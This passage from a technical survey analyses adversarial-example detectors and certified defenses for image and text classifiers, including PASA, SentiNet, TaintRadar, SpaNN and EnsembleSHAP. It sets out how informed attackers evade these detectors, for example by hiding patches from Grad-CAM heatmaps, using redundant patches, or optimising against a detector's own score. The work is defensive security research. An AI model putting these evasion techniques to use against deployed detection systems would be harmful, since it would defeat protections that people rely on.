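Attacking both measurements took about 436 times as long as ordinary PGD, and the paper presents this extra computation as an advantage of PASA. But the attack took about half a minute per image on one older graphics card, which is little for an attacker who needs a single image, such as a forged document. A thousand images would take about eight hours. The delay would matter more to someone who had to alter live video frame by frame.

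An attacker could also do most of the damage with little computation. Matching only the logits took 0.32 seconds and lowered the AUC to 0.76. Attacking only the map took 82 times as long and lowered the AUC slightly more. Combining the two lowered it by 0.07 more than matching the logits alone.

The paper gives only AUCs for these attacks, so it is unclear how many images PASA would catch at a usable threshold. The result for BIM at 8/255 suggests very few, because PASA caught just 3.2% of those images at a 1% FPR, even though its AUC of 0.75 was higher than for the combined attack. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also discard the images it flags and try again, as Carlini did with AmI.

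### What completeness guarantees

Bhusal and colleagues argue that IG is harder to deceive than other attribution methods because it satisfies completeness. To see why, take one class c and one baseline b. The scores for class c sum to f_c(x) − f_c(b) on the clean image and to f_c(x\*) − f_c(b) on the tampered one. Subtracting one sum from the other removes the baseline:

Σᵢ [IGᵢ(x\*) − IGᵢ(x)] = f_c(x\*) − f_c(x)

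Positive and negative changes can cancel in this sum, but they can't cancel once we take their absolute values. Therefore

‖IG(x\*) − IG(x)‖₁ ≥ |f_c(x\*) − f_c(x)|

If an attack lowers the true class's logit from 8 to 2, the importance scores for that class must change by at least 6 in total, however the attacker spreads the change.

The bound compares the tampered image with the clean original, which a detector never sees. The detector also computes the map for whichever class the model predicts, so it would be looking at different classes before and after the attack. Those two maps can have equal sums and can even be identical. Consider a model with three features and two classes:

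f_A = 4x₁ + 4x₂ − 50x₃

f_B = 4x₁ + 4x₂ + 50x₃

The baseline is zero for every feature, and the attacker moves x₃ from −0.01 to 0.01.

| Input | f_A | f_B | Prediction | IG scores for the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, −0.01) | 8.5 | 7.5 | A | 4, 4, 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 0.01) | 7.5 | 8.5 | B | 4, 4, 0.5 |

The label changes while the map the detector receives stays the same. The bound still holds for each class separately. The scores for A go from (4, 4, 0.5) to (4, 4, −0.5), a change of 1, which equals the drop in A's logit.

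PASA compares a tampered image with a noisy copy of itself, so here the bound means that the predicted class's map must change at least as much as its logit. This may even help the attacker on CIFAR-10, where the suspicious images are the ones that react too little to noise. Making the logit react more forces the map to react as well.

### Comparing the maps of two classes

Bhusal and colleagues cite a stronger result from Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. It measures the change in the maps of both the true class y and the false class t:

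D = ½ (‖I_y(x) − I_y(x\*)‖₁ + ‖I_t(x) − I_t(x\*)‖₁)

Here I_y and I_t are the maps for the two classes, from any method that satisfies completeness. By the one-class bound, the map for y changes by at least f_y(x) − f_y(x\*), and the map for t by at least f_t(x\*) − f_t(x). Adding these gives the true class's lead before the attack plus the false class's lead after it. The false class's lead can't be negative if the attack succeeded, so

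D ≥ ½ (f_y(x) − f_t(x))

This formula does not include the limit on the size of the attack, so the bound is the same for an attacker who changes every pixel by the maximum as for one who changes a few pixels slightly.

The one-class bound does not guarantee that the map changes when the prediction does. Suppose the true class has a logit of 8 and the false class's logit rises from 2 to 9. The true class's logit has not moved, so the bound allows its map to stay the same. The two-class measure must be at least 3, half of the true class's original lead of 6.

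Boopathy and colleagues searched for attacks that fooled the classifier while changing the maps as little as possible. With CAM on CIFAR-10, the smallest change they found averaged 1.95 when they counted only the true class and 2.50 when they also counted a second class. With IG, the method PASA uses, the averages were 4.95 and 4.98, so counting the second class made almost no difference.

Computing D requires the clean original and the true label, which a detector doesn't have but a defender does during training. Boopathy and colleagues therefore trained networks to keep their maps stable under attack, weighting each false class by its predicted probability because the defender can't know which one an attacker will choose. On CIFAR-10, one such network had 27% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, compared with 17% after ordinary adversarial training. Training that stabilized only the true class's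 map gave 6.5% accuracy under attack. Completeness thus seems more useful for making a classifier robust than for detecting attacks on it.

### Detectors tested against informed attackers in 2026

Three papers from 2026 attack detectors more directly than the PASA tests did, but none of the detectors uses attribution. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, train a second network, the verifier, on images designed to fool both it and the classifier. The verifier flags an image if it assigns a low probability to the classifier's label. They also attacked four simpler detectors, using each one's own suspicion score. *GraphRectify* describes a detector that learns relationships between features from four internal layers. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the Mahalanobis detector and others that rely on distances between internal features.

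| Detector | Evidence | Result under informed attack |
|---|---|---|
| PASA | Logits and importance map | AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.69 |
| Verifier | A second network's confidence | 51–57% of L∞ attacks passed |
| Four simpler detectors | Confidence, logits or internal features | 97–100% of L∞ attacks passed |
| GraphRectify | Internal features | Average AUC of 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis detector in Borji's tests | Internal features | Detection fell from 100% to 0% |

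On CIFAR-10, the simpler detectors' AUCs fell to between 0.01 and 0.03, so an attacked image nearly always looked less suspicious than a clean one. This can happen when the attack optimises the detector's own score. PASA's AUC of 0.69 might mean that importance maps are harder to control, but the attack on PASA optimised a substitute objective, and that alone could explain the difference.

The verifier resisted attacks because its training included images designed to fool it. Without those images, its AUC under PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.01. Its protection also depended on the type of change. Under an L2 limit of 3, 96% of attacks passed on CIFAR-10, compared with 38% on STL-10, another set of photographs. STL-10 images are originally 96 × 96 pixels, so if Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept that size, the same L2 limit allowed a much smaller change per pixel than on CIFAR-10.

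GraphRectify's high AUC calls for more caution because one-step FGSM evaded the detector better (AUC 0.84) than a 100-step attack did (0.91). A longer search should normally do at least as well. The attacks did fool the classifier, reducing its accuracy to 9%. But the longer attack may have used its extra steps to make the classifier's wrong answers more confident, because it gave fooling the classifier and evading the detector the same fixed weight throughout. *GraphRectify* also covers only L∞ attacks.

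Borji reversed the usual threat by changing images so much that people can't recognise them while the classifier keeps the original label. This may be easier than evading PASA, because the attacker doesn't have to make the classifier mislabel an image that still looks normal. Adding the feature distance to the attack's objective cut detection to zero, with the label preserved on at least 99% of images. A detector fitted to separate data failed too, so the attacker didn't need the defender's exact parameters. Detection rates for the other detectors based on typical feature distances also fell to 0%, and one based on nearest neighbours never flagged these images, even before the attacker took it into account.

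### Robust detection implies robust classification

A more general result applies to every detector, whatever evidence it examines. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector contains the means to build a robust classifier. Suppose a detector accepts a clean image with the correct label and, for every change up to a distance ε, either flags the result or still labels it correctly. The following procedure then classifies correctly after any change up to ε/2:

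1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts the image, use the label it gives.
2. If it flags the image, search all images within ε/2 for one that it accepts, and use that label.

The search always succeeds, because the clean original is within ε/2 of the tampered image. If the search finds a different image first, that image is also within ε/2 of the tampered one, and so within ε of the original. The detector's guarantee covers that distance, so the label is correct.

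The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust up to ε/2, a defender can flag any image that lies within ε/2 of an image the classifier labels differently. This catches every misclassified attacked image within ε of its original, because the point halfway between the two is close enough to the original to be labelled correctly.

Neither search is practical for a deep network, so the theorem does not rule out a useful detector, but it can be used to check published claims. Tramèr notes that the evidence suggests a lack of training data limits robust classification more than a lack of computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore probably less robust than reported. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy against L2 changes of 2.9, which implies a classifier with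 75% robust accuracy at 1.45. The best known classifier at the time reached 30%.

The reported results of 12 out of 14 published detectors implied classifiers much better than the best of the time. One exception was the masking detector of Jha and colleagues, whose results imply only 30% accuracy at a perturbation of 1/255 on ImageNet, where the best classifier reached 55%. The other was an earlier noise-based detector, which a later attack bypassed, according to Bhusal and colleagues. A detector can therefore pass this check because its claims are modest enough to be plausible, and still be insecure.

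PASA's results at 64/255 look implausible by this standard. At a 5% FPR on the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it missed at most 5.6% of the images from FGSM, PGD and BIM. If that held for all attacks, it would imply a classifier with about 89% accuracy at 32/255, minus the original classifier's error rate on clean images. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 44% accuracy at 13/255. PASA's own results also rule out such robustness, because an attacker who may change pixels by up to 64/255 may also change them by 8/255, where PASA caught only 10.9% of BIM images.

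The theorem also applies to detectors that use importance scores, because it treats the detector as a single function from images to labels or alarms. It requires a true distance between images, so it does not cover adversarial patches. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of adjoining pixels it covers. Two small patches in opposite corners do not add up to one patch of twice the size, so the proof's step of adding two distances of ε/2 fails.

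## SpaNN and the detection of several adversarial patches

Adversarial patches are the clearest physical form of group tampering. The attacker controls every pixel in one or more regions and can print the result and stick it to an object. Jha and colleagues' masking detector caught nearly all the patches in tests with one patch per image, but an attacker can use several. SpaNN, a detector from 2025, is designed for images with multiple patches. Earlier detectors usually look for a single suspicious region and test how much it influences the label.

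### Pasting the region onto other images

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, test whether a suspicious region can change the labels of other images. Their detector finds the region with a Grad-CAM heatmap:

1. Compute the heatmap for the predicted label and keep everything above 15% of its maximum.
2. Make further versions of this region by subtracting areas that support other likely labels, so that less of the real object remains.
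3. Paste each region onto 100 clean images and count how many take on the suspicious label.
4. Paste random noise of the same shape onto the same images and record the network's average confidence.
5. Flag the input if the region changes many labels but the noise leaves confidence high.

SentiNet uses the noise test because a large region can change labels just by covering the object. With patches that filled about 25% of each ImageNet photograph, SentiNet caught 333 of 338 successful attacks and flagged 4.8% of clean photographs. In a video of a banana beside a printed patch, it caught 93.7% of the frames with the patch and flagged 9.8% of the frames without it.

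Chou and colleagues designed SentiNet to detect attacks confined to one small, contiguous region, and they list separate patches as a possible weakness. But its masks come from thresholding a heatmap, which can leave two regions as easily as one. When they put two patches in each image, SentiNet caught 368 of 369 successful attacks, and its masks covered much of both patches 97.4% of the time.

SentiNet depends more on the patch working on other images. In *Detecting Localized Adversarial Examples*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) made adversarial glasses for particular people in face-recognition photographs. Their reproduction of SentiNet detected 0.72% of 978 successful attacks.

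### Removing the region

Li and colleagues' own detector, TaintRadar, detected 73.42% of the glasses. It uses late-layer gradients to find the region that supports the predicted label and suppresses the others, and fills that region in. It then takes the K labels whose logits rise most, finds the region that suppressed each one, and keeps only the overlap of these regions. The overlap is small in a clean photograph, where different parts of the object suppress different labels, but a patch tends to suppress many labels from one place. TaintRadar then fills in the overlap and flags the image if the predicted label drops too far in the ranking. For ImageNet, K was 9 and the threshold was 2 places.

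In this overlap step, TaintRadar relies on one compact region. It caught 91.5% of images with the same patch in two corners, compared with 88–97% for one patch of that size in a corner. But identical patches suppress the same labels, so both can remain after the overlap step. If one patch suppressed five of the nine labels and another suppressed the other four, no region would be common to all nine, and TaintRadar would remove nothing. Li and colleagues did not test this case, but they acknowledge that TaintRadar cannot locate small stickers scattered over a traffic sign, because the late layer is too coarse.

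An informed attacker can also exploit the ranking by choosing a false label that already ranked second on the clean image. Removing the patch may then lower that label only from first place to second. When Li and colleagues chose false labels this way for patches aimed at one class of image, detection fell to 68.44%.

They also attacked the whole detector at once, changing 7% of each of 200 images. They report a 25% success rate, which they describe as 75% robustness. However, only 79 of the images fooled the classifier without the detector. If the 25% refers to all 200 images, about 50 of those 79 (63%) would have got past the detector.

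### Hiding a patch from the heatmap

SentiNet and TaintRadar both start from a heatmap, so an attacker might evade them by keeping the patch out of it. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, search for a patch that minimises

−log f_t(x̃) + λ Σ Ĝᵢ(x̃), summed over positions i inside the patch

Here x̃ is the image with the patch, t is the false label, and Ĝ is the Grad-CAM heatmap for that label, scaled to sum to 1. The first term rewards the false label and the second penalises importance on the patch. The table shows how often ordinary and hidden patches produced the false label, and the average share of the heatmap inside them.

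| Network | Ordinary patch: success | Share of heatmap | Hidden patch: success | Share of heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

The patch covered 8.2% of the image, so the hidden versions received no more importance than an average area of the same size. Subramanya and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM does not reliably show the cause of a prediction. Their evidence for this is stronger than ADV2's because the attacker changed only the patch, so the cause of the false label must lie inside it. Grad-CAM is probably unreliable here because each late-layer neuron responds to a large part of the image, so a patch can raise activity well beyond its borders.

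Deletion was harder to fool. On another network, the patch's share of an importance map made by covering small squares fell from 80.4% to 31.6%, which is still high for the patch's size.

Chou and colleagues had less success with a similar attack on SentiNet. At best, their patches fooled the classifier and escaped the heatmap about 10% of the time. Their patches had to work on any image, whereas Subramanya's team optimised most of theirs for one image each. This difference explains at most part of the gap, because Subramanya's team also made reusable patches for 20 labels, and for 19 of those labels the patches succeeded on at least 84% of images, with at most 3.7% of the heatmap inside the patch. The two teams also used different networks and measures. Chou's team counted images on which both goals succeeded, while Subramanya's reported success and average heatmap share separately. The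 10% figure is therefore weak evidence that hiding a patch is inherently difficult.

### Two patches that are each sufficient

A detector that finds every patch can still fail if it tests them one at a time. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph of a stop sign a logit of 6 for "stop" and 0 for "speed limit". The attacker adds patches A and B, each of which raises the "speed limit" logit by 8.

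| Patches removed | "Stop" | "Speed limit" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 16 | Speed limit |
| A | 6 | 8 | Speed limit |
| B | 6 | 8 | Speed limit |
| A and B | 6 | 0 | Stop |

If an image contains two adversarial patches and either one alone is enough to keep the false label in place, a detector that covers one region at a time misses the attack. Themis, the system in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (2022), has this weakness. It looks for windows where many neurons in the early layers are highly active, covers each window in turn, and raises an alarm if the output changes.

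SentiNet's pasting test would do better here because the detector would need to find only one patch. Patch A alone adds 8, which is enough to change the label of any clean image whose true label leads by less than 8. If each patch added 4 instead, removing one would restore "stop", but pasting one onto a clean image with a lead of 6 would not change its label.

A defender could run both tests, but an attacker might still evade them by choosing an image whose true label leads by only 3. A patch that adds 4 can then maintain the false label after the other patch is removed, but it is too weak to change the label of clean images with a lead of 6.

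### Sweeping through the thresholds

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025), in *SpaNN*, avoid having to pick out a region. Their detector looks at how the pattern of strong responses changes as the definition of "strong" changes:

1. Add up the outputs of all channels in an early layer to get a single two-dimensional map.
2. Make 20 black-and-white copies of the map. The first keeps every neuron, the second keeps those with at least 5% of the maximum activation, and so on up to 95%.
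3. Group neighbouring neurons in each copy into clusters with DBSCAN, an algorithm that doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
4. Record four numbers for each copy: the neurons that remain, the clusters, the average distance between neurons within a cluster, and how much that distance varies between clusters.
5. Feed the resulting 80 numbers to a small neural network, which returns a suspicion score from 0 to 1.

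In the stop-sign example, suppose the activation is 1.0 in patch A, 0.8 in patch B, 0.4 on the sign and 0.15 elsewhere. The clean image has the same values without the patches, so its maximum is 0.4.

| Threshold, as a share of the maximum | Tampered image: what remains | Clusters | Clean image: what remains | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | A | 1 | Sign | 1 |
| 70% | A and B | 2 | Sign | 1 |
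| 30% | A, B and sign | 3 | Everything | 1 |
| 10% | Everything | 1 | Everything | 1 |

A detector that used only the 90% threshold would miss patch B. Across all four thresholds, the cluster counts are 1, 2, 3, 1 for the tampered image and 1, 1, 1, 1 for the clean one. A clean photograph of several bright objects could produce similar counts, so SpaNN also needs the other measurements and a trained classifier.

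*Saliuitl* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses the same sweep to repair images. After detecting an attack, it fills in the most active areas first, then lowers the threshold until the label changes or the filled area becomes too large. In the example, filling in patch A at 90% changes nothing, but filling in both patches at 70% restores "stop".

On ImageNet, Saliuitl recovered the correct label for 88.7% of successful attacks with one patch, 85.4% with two and 84.4% with four. Themis's recovery rate fell from 92.9% with one patch to 17.9% with two and 9.5% with four. Byrd Victorica and colleagues attribute this drop to its use of single square windows. PatchCleanser, whose provable guarantee assumes one patch, fell from 59.5% to 9.9% and 6.3%. Patch shape also matters, since Saliuitl recovered only 50.7% of images with a triangular patch.

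### What an activation map leaves out

SpaNN computes its map from activations rather than gradients. The map shows how strongly early neurons respond to each part of the image, but not whether that response affects the label, so it is not an importance map in the sense used for the other detectors.

This makes SpaNN immune to the redundancy in the two-patch example, because a second sufficient patch adds activity instead of cancelling the first one's score. SpaNN can also detect patches that fail to change the label. On single-patch ImageNet attacks that failed in this way, it was 96.4% accurate, compared with 59.2% for Themis. But SpaNN might also flag a harmless poster with a striking pattern.

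SpaNN's results therefore do not show that gradient-based detectors can handle several patches. The four defences it was compared with did not use gradients to find patches either. Themis uses activations, Jedi looks for areas with unusually high entropy, and NAPGuard is a network trained to recognise patches. ObjectSeeker repeatedly covers the part of the image on one side of a line and checks whether new objects appear.

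### Detection with one, two and four patches

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN on two tasks. On the INRIA and Pascal VOC photographs, the patches were meant to hide objects from YOLOv2, a network that draws boxes around objects. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the patches were meant to make a ResNet-50 choose any wrong label. The researchers kept the total patch area constant as they increased the number of patches. They trained SpaNN only on clean images and images with single-patch attacks.

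The table gives detection accuracy on an equal mix of successful attacks and clean images, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector used its best setting.

| Images | Patches | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard | ObjectSeeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 1 | 90.2% | 87.9% | 68.9% | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| INRIA | 2 | 95.1% | 92.6% | 62.3% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Pascal VOC | 1 | 86.1% | 80.5% | 65.2% | 56.7% | 57.6% |
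| Pascal VOC | 2 | 91.2% | 83.5% | 62.3% | 65.1% | 53.3% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 96.7% | 97.7% | 89.1% | 69.8% | n/a |
| ImageNet | 2 | 96.6% | 63.9% | 83.0% | 75.8% | n/a |
| ImageNet | 4 | 97.3% | 57.8% | 80.0% | 88.7% | n/a |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 98.8% | 95.0% | 90.2% | 75.9% | n/a |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 98.8% | 79.6% | 81.0% | 82.8% | n/a |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 99.8% | 69.2% | 62.0% | 93.4% | n/a |

Themis's accuracy of 63.9% with two patches on ImageNet means its true positive rate was only about 28 percentage points above its false positive rate, compared with 95 points for one patch. Splitting the patch also helped the attacker fool the classifier. The supplement to *Saliuitl* (2025) reports attack success rates on ImageNet of 89.6% for one patch, 94.3% for two and 98.5% for four.

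Themis did not perform worse with two patches on INRIA and Pascal VOC, perhaps because the researchers shrank an existing patch and used it twice instead of optimising two patches together. Each copy may have been too weak to hide the object on its own, in which case covering either one would have exposed the attack.

SpaNN needs retraining for each dataset. A version trained without attacked images was about 94% accurate on ImageNet, counting both successful and failed attacks. On Pascal VOC, its accuracy was only 72% against the single patch used in the main tests.

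### An attacker who knows SpaNN

The informed attacker looks for a patch p that minimises

(1 − γ)·L(p) + γ·S(p)

L(p) is low when the patch hides objects, S(p) is SpaNN's average suspicion score, and γ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading detection. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tried seven values of γ from 0 to 0.95 on INRIA, with five patches for each. Raising γ lowered SpaNN's detection rate, but the patches' ability to hide people fell even faster.

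The same patches weakened the other detectors, although the attack did not target them. Themis and Jedi did much worse than their papers reported against informed attackers. ObjectSeeker's detection fell because it depends on the patch changing the output. NAPGuard still performed well at most settings but dropped sharply at γ = 0.95, by more than SpaNN did.

The paper reports separately how often an attack works and how often it escapes detection, so these results don't show how often it does both. If a patch hid people in 40 of 100 images and SpaNN missed the patch in 40 of the 100, the attack could have done both in anywhere from 0 to 40 images.

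The attack may also have been weak. SpaNN's thresholds and cluster counts stay constant under most small pixel changes, so they give an optimiser no gradient to follow. Li and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in TaintRadar by replacing the hard threshold with a smooth curve, but the SpaNN paper mentions no such step. Without one, raising γ could make the patch weaker but no better at evading the detector. The test also used only one patch per object, so SpaNN's main advantage, its handling of several patches, has not been tested against an informed attacker.

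## EnsembleSHAP and voting over random groups of features

A defender can classify many incomplete copies of an input and take a majority vote, so that each altered feature influences only some of the votes. The defender can then prove that altering up to a certain number of features cannot change the label. EnsembleSHAP computes importance scores from the same votes and adds a guarantee about finding the altered features.

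### Voting on incomplete inputs

Tin Kam Ho proposed the random subspace method in 1998 to improve decision trees. For an input with d features, it works as follows:

1. Choose k of the features at random and hide the rest.
2. Classify what remains with an ordinary model, called the base classifier.
3. Repeat many times and return the label with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, turned this into a defence for images. They train the base classifier on incomplete images so that it learns to classify mostly blank inputs. They also give hidden pixels a code that no real colour has, because the classifier couldn't distinguish a hidden pixel coded as black from one that is black in the image.

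### How many features an attacker has to change

Let p be the share of all possible subsets that vote for the winning label, and p′ the share that vote for the runner-up. Moving one vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two votes, so an attacker has to change at least (p − p′)/2 of the subsets. The attacker can only change subsets that contain an altered feature. If T features are altered, the share of such subsets is

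touched(T) = 1 − C(d − T, k) / C(d, k)

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. The label cannot change while touched(T) is below (p − p′)/2.

Suppose d = 100, p = 0.9 and p′ = 0.1, so the attacker has to change 40% of the subsets.

| Features altered | Subsets touched, k = 10 | Subsets touched, k = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 19.1% | 75.3% |
| 4 | 34.8% | 94.1% |
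| 5 | 41.6% | 97.2% |

With k = 10, the attacker needs at least five features. With k = 50, one might be enough.

The bound holds for any group of up to four features the attacker chooses, because it depends only on counts of subsets, not on what the features do. Planting redundant cues or hiding them from an importance map therefore does not help the attacker. But each feature counts separately toward the limit of four, so a single software library with six features would exceed it unless the defender treated the library as one feature.

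In this example, 47.8% of the subsets contain at least one of six altered features, and 53.3% contain at least one of seven, so even a unanimous vote can't guarantee the label against seven. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) points out that this limit depends on the sampling settings, not on the classifier. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proved that no stronger guarantee for the winning label is possible without assumptions about the base classifier.

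The guarantee also concerns stability, not correctness. The attack in *Breaking certified defenses* (2020) changes inputs by more than certified classifiers allow for, causing them to produce wrong labels with strong guarantees of stability.

### The price in accuracy

With a smaller k, each altered feature appears in fewer subsets, but the base classifier has less evidence to use. The table shows some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column is the number of altered pixels that the guarantee covers for the median test image, counting misclassified images as failures. They estimated the votes from random samples, so each guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

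| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 99.1% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 93.0% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

Levine and Feizi's attack on MNIST needed to change a median of 31 pixels, well above the guaranteed 8. The true robustness may lie anywhere between the two, since the attack did not use gradients and a better one might need fewer pixels.

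Voting works only if small random subsets are enough to identify the true label, so the genuine evidence must be redundant. With d = 100 and k = 10, suppose 20 features each suffice to identify the label. About 90.5% of subsets then contain at least one of them. If the label instead depends on two particular features together, only 0.9% of subsets contain both, and the vote will usually be wrong.

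Some real tasks are of the second kind. In *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied memes whose picture and caption are each harmless alone but hateful together. Voting over separate random samples of the picture and the caption certified none of these memes, no matter what share of each the method kept.

The same trade-off applies to language models. According to *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), the guarantee vanishes as k approaches the full prompt length. A small k gives a stronger guarantee, but only if the model has been trained to respond correctly to prompts with most of the words missing.

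### Giving each feature a single vote

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) presents Feature Partition Aggregation (FPA), which divides the features into non-overlapping groups and trains a separate model on each. FPA needs no random sampling. One altered feature can change at most one vote, so the number of altered features the prediction is guaranteed to withstand is half the vote gap between the top two labels, rounded down after allowing for ties.

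The effect of the altered features now depends on how they are distributed among the models. Suppose ten models each read ten features, and nine of the models vote for the true label. Five altered features could reverse the result if they belong to five different models, but can change only one vote if they all belong to the same model. A defender could therefore assign all the features of a software library to one model.

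For images, Hammoudeh and Lowd do the opposite and give each model pixels from all over the image, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. The drawback is that a 5 × 5 patch can alter the inputs of 25 different models.

The table compares FPA with Jia and colleagues' version of randomized ablation. The Weather task is to predict a temperature to within 3°C, and the Ames task is to predict a house price to within 15%.

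| Data | Ablation: median guarantee | Ablation: accuracy | FPA: median guarantee | FPA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 pixels | 64.7% | 13 pixels | 62.4% |
| MNIST | 10 pixels | 93.1% | 12 pixels | 87.2% |
| Weather | 1 feature | 75.2% | 4 features | 76.1% |
| Ames | 1 feature | 67.2% | 3 features | 65.5% |

FPA used 115 models on CIFAR-10, so each model received only about nine of the 1,024 pixels. A certified prediction took 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, which runs the base classifier up to 100,000 times. FPA's guarantee is exact and holds even if the attacker tampered with the same features in the training data. However, no model can use a combination of features from different groups. Letting the groups overlap would reduce this problem, but finding the best guarantee is then intractable in general.

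A defender who expects a single patch can do better with a method designed for patches. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) relies on the altered pixels being adjacent. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison on CIFAR-10, this method guaranteed the correct label for 57.7% of images against a 5 × 5 patch, compared with 41.0% for FPA. Against 24-pixel rectangles, it guaranteed between 0% and 72.7%, depending on the rectangle's shape. FPA guaranteed 41.6% against any 24 altered pixels, in one patch or several.

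### Importance scores from the same votes

*EnsembleSHAP* scores a feature by how often the subsets that contain it vote for the predicted label:

scoreᵢ = (1/k) × share of all subsets that contain feature i and vote for the predicted label

EnsembleSHAP splits each subset's vote equally among its k features, so the scores of all features add up to p, the predicted label's share of the vote.

For example, a base classifier that reads two words at a time casts ten votes on a five-word text, one for each pair of words. All ten votes originally go to the true label. An attacker then alters words A and B so that any pair containing either one produces a vote for the false label, which wins by seven votes to three.

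| Word | Pairs that vote for the false label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 0.20 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 0.20 |
| C, D and E | 2 of 4 each | 0.10 each |

LOO on a classifier that takes all five words as input would score both A and B at zero because of this redundancy, whereas the voting scores rank both at the top. C, D and E score above zero only because they appear in pairs with A and B, so the ranking is more informative than the size of a score. The paper proves that the Shapley values for the vote, which are the averages that SHAP estimates, rank the words in the same order as the voting scores.

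Gradients could not safely replace these scores. In *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness*, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with some pixels hidden and found that most of the largest gradients were at the hidden pixels, which could not have contributed to the prediction.

### What certified detection promises

Suppose an attack moves votes directly from the true label to a false one. At least (p − p′)/2 of the subsets must switch, and each of them contains an altered feature, which receives 1/k of the new vote. The altered features' scores for the false label therefore rise by at least (p − p′)/(2k) in total. Unaltered features also gain, but only from subsets they share with altered ones.

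*EnsembleSHAP* turns this into a guarantee. If an attacker changes the label by altering at most T features, at least r of those features will be among the e with the highest scores. The theorem is simplest when every feature has the same score for the false label before the attack. It then guarantees r features if

p − p′ ≥ (2k/d) × [(r − 1) + (T − r + 1)·s]

Here s is the share of an unaltered feature's subsets that also contain an altered feature. The reasoning is that even if r − 1 of the altered features each gain the maximum of 1/d, the others must still gain more on average than s/d, the most an unaltered feature can gain.

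The image tests used vision networks on photographs divided into small square patches, each treated as one feature. The base classifier received 5% of the patches at a time, and the method reported the 5% with the highest scores. The table shows the average share of altered patches that the method was guaranteed to report.

| Images | Accuracy of the vote | 1 patch altered | 3 patches | 5 patches |
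|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72% | 90% | 77% | 64% |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 94% | 96% | 89% | 84% |
| ImageNet-100 (a hundred classes) | 70% | 86% | 74% | 63% |

These rates overstate what the second guarantee adds to the first. With 256 patches, 13 of them visible, and equal initial scores, the formula guarantees that all five altered patches will be identified only if the vote gap is at least 43 percentage points. Above 46 points, altering five patches cannot change the label. With a gap of 20 points, where an attack might succeed, the formula guarantees identifying only two of the five. The published rates average over the test images, apparently including those the vote already protects.

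The proof also has a gap when there are more than two labels, because a false label can win without gaining any votes. Suppose k = 1, and ten features cast five votes for label A, three for B, one for C and one for D. The attacker alters three of A's features so that they vote for C, D and a fifth label, E. B now wins with its original three votes, and the altered features all score zero for B. The theorem guarantees that one of them is in the top four, but fourth place is a tie between the three altered features and four untouched ones, so an untouched feature could take it. The basic voting guarantee does not have this problem, but the certified detection rates for all three image collections need a better proof.

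### Finding the altered words is not the same as raising an alarm

Certified detection applies only when an attack has changed the label. The method also lists the highest-scoring features of a clean input, so a defender needs another way to tell whether an attack has happened.

One option is to delete the highest-scoring features and see whether the label changes, as the masking detector of Jha and colleagues does. The *EnsembleSHAP* experiments indicate how well this might work. They used sentences from film reviews (SST-2), whole film reviews (IMDb) and news reports (AG News), and an attack called TextFooler that replaces words with synonyms. The table shows how often deleting the highest-scoring 10% of words changed the label.

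| Texts | Clean | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 36.5% | 68.0% |
| IMDb | 60.0% | 98.0% |
| AG News | 17.5% | 90.5% |

A detector using this test would flag between 17.5% and 60% of clean texts. The scores are more useful for investigating an error that someone has already noticed.

TextFooler often changed the result of the vote itself. Each subset contained 20% of the words, so even a unanimous vote could guarantee an unchanged label only if the attacker replaced at most three words. The experiments also made the attack stronger by omitting TextFooler's usual check that the altered text has a similar meaning.

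| Texts | Attack success rate | Average words replaced | Share of replaced words in the top ten |
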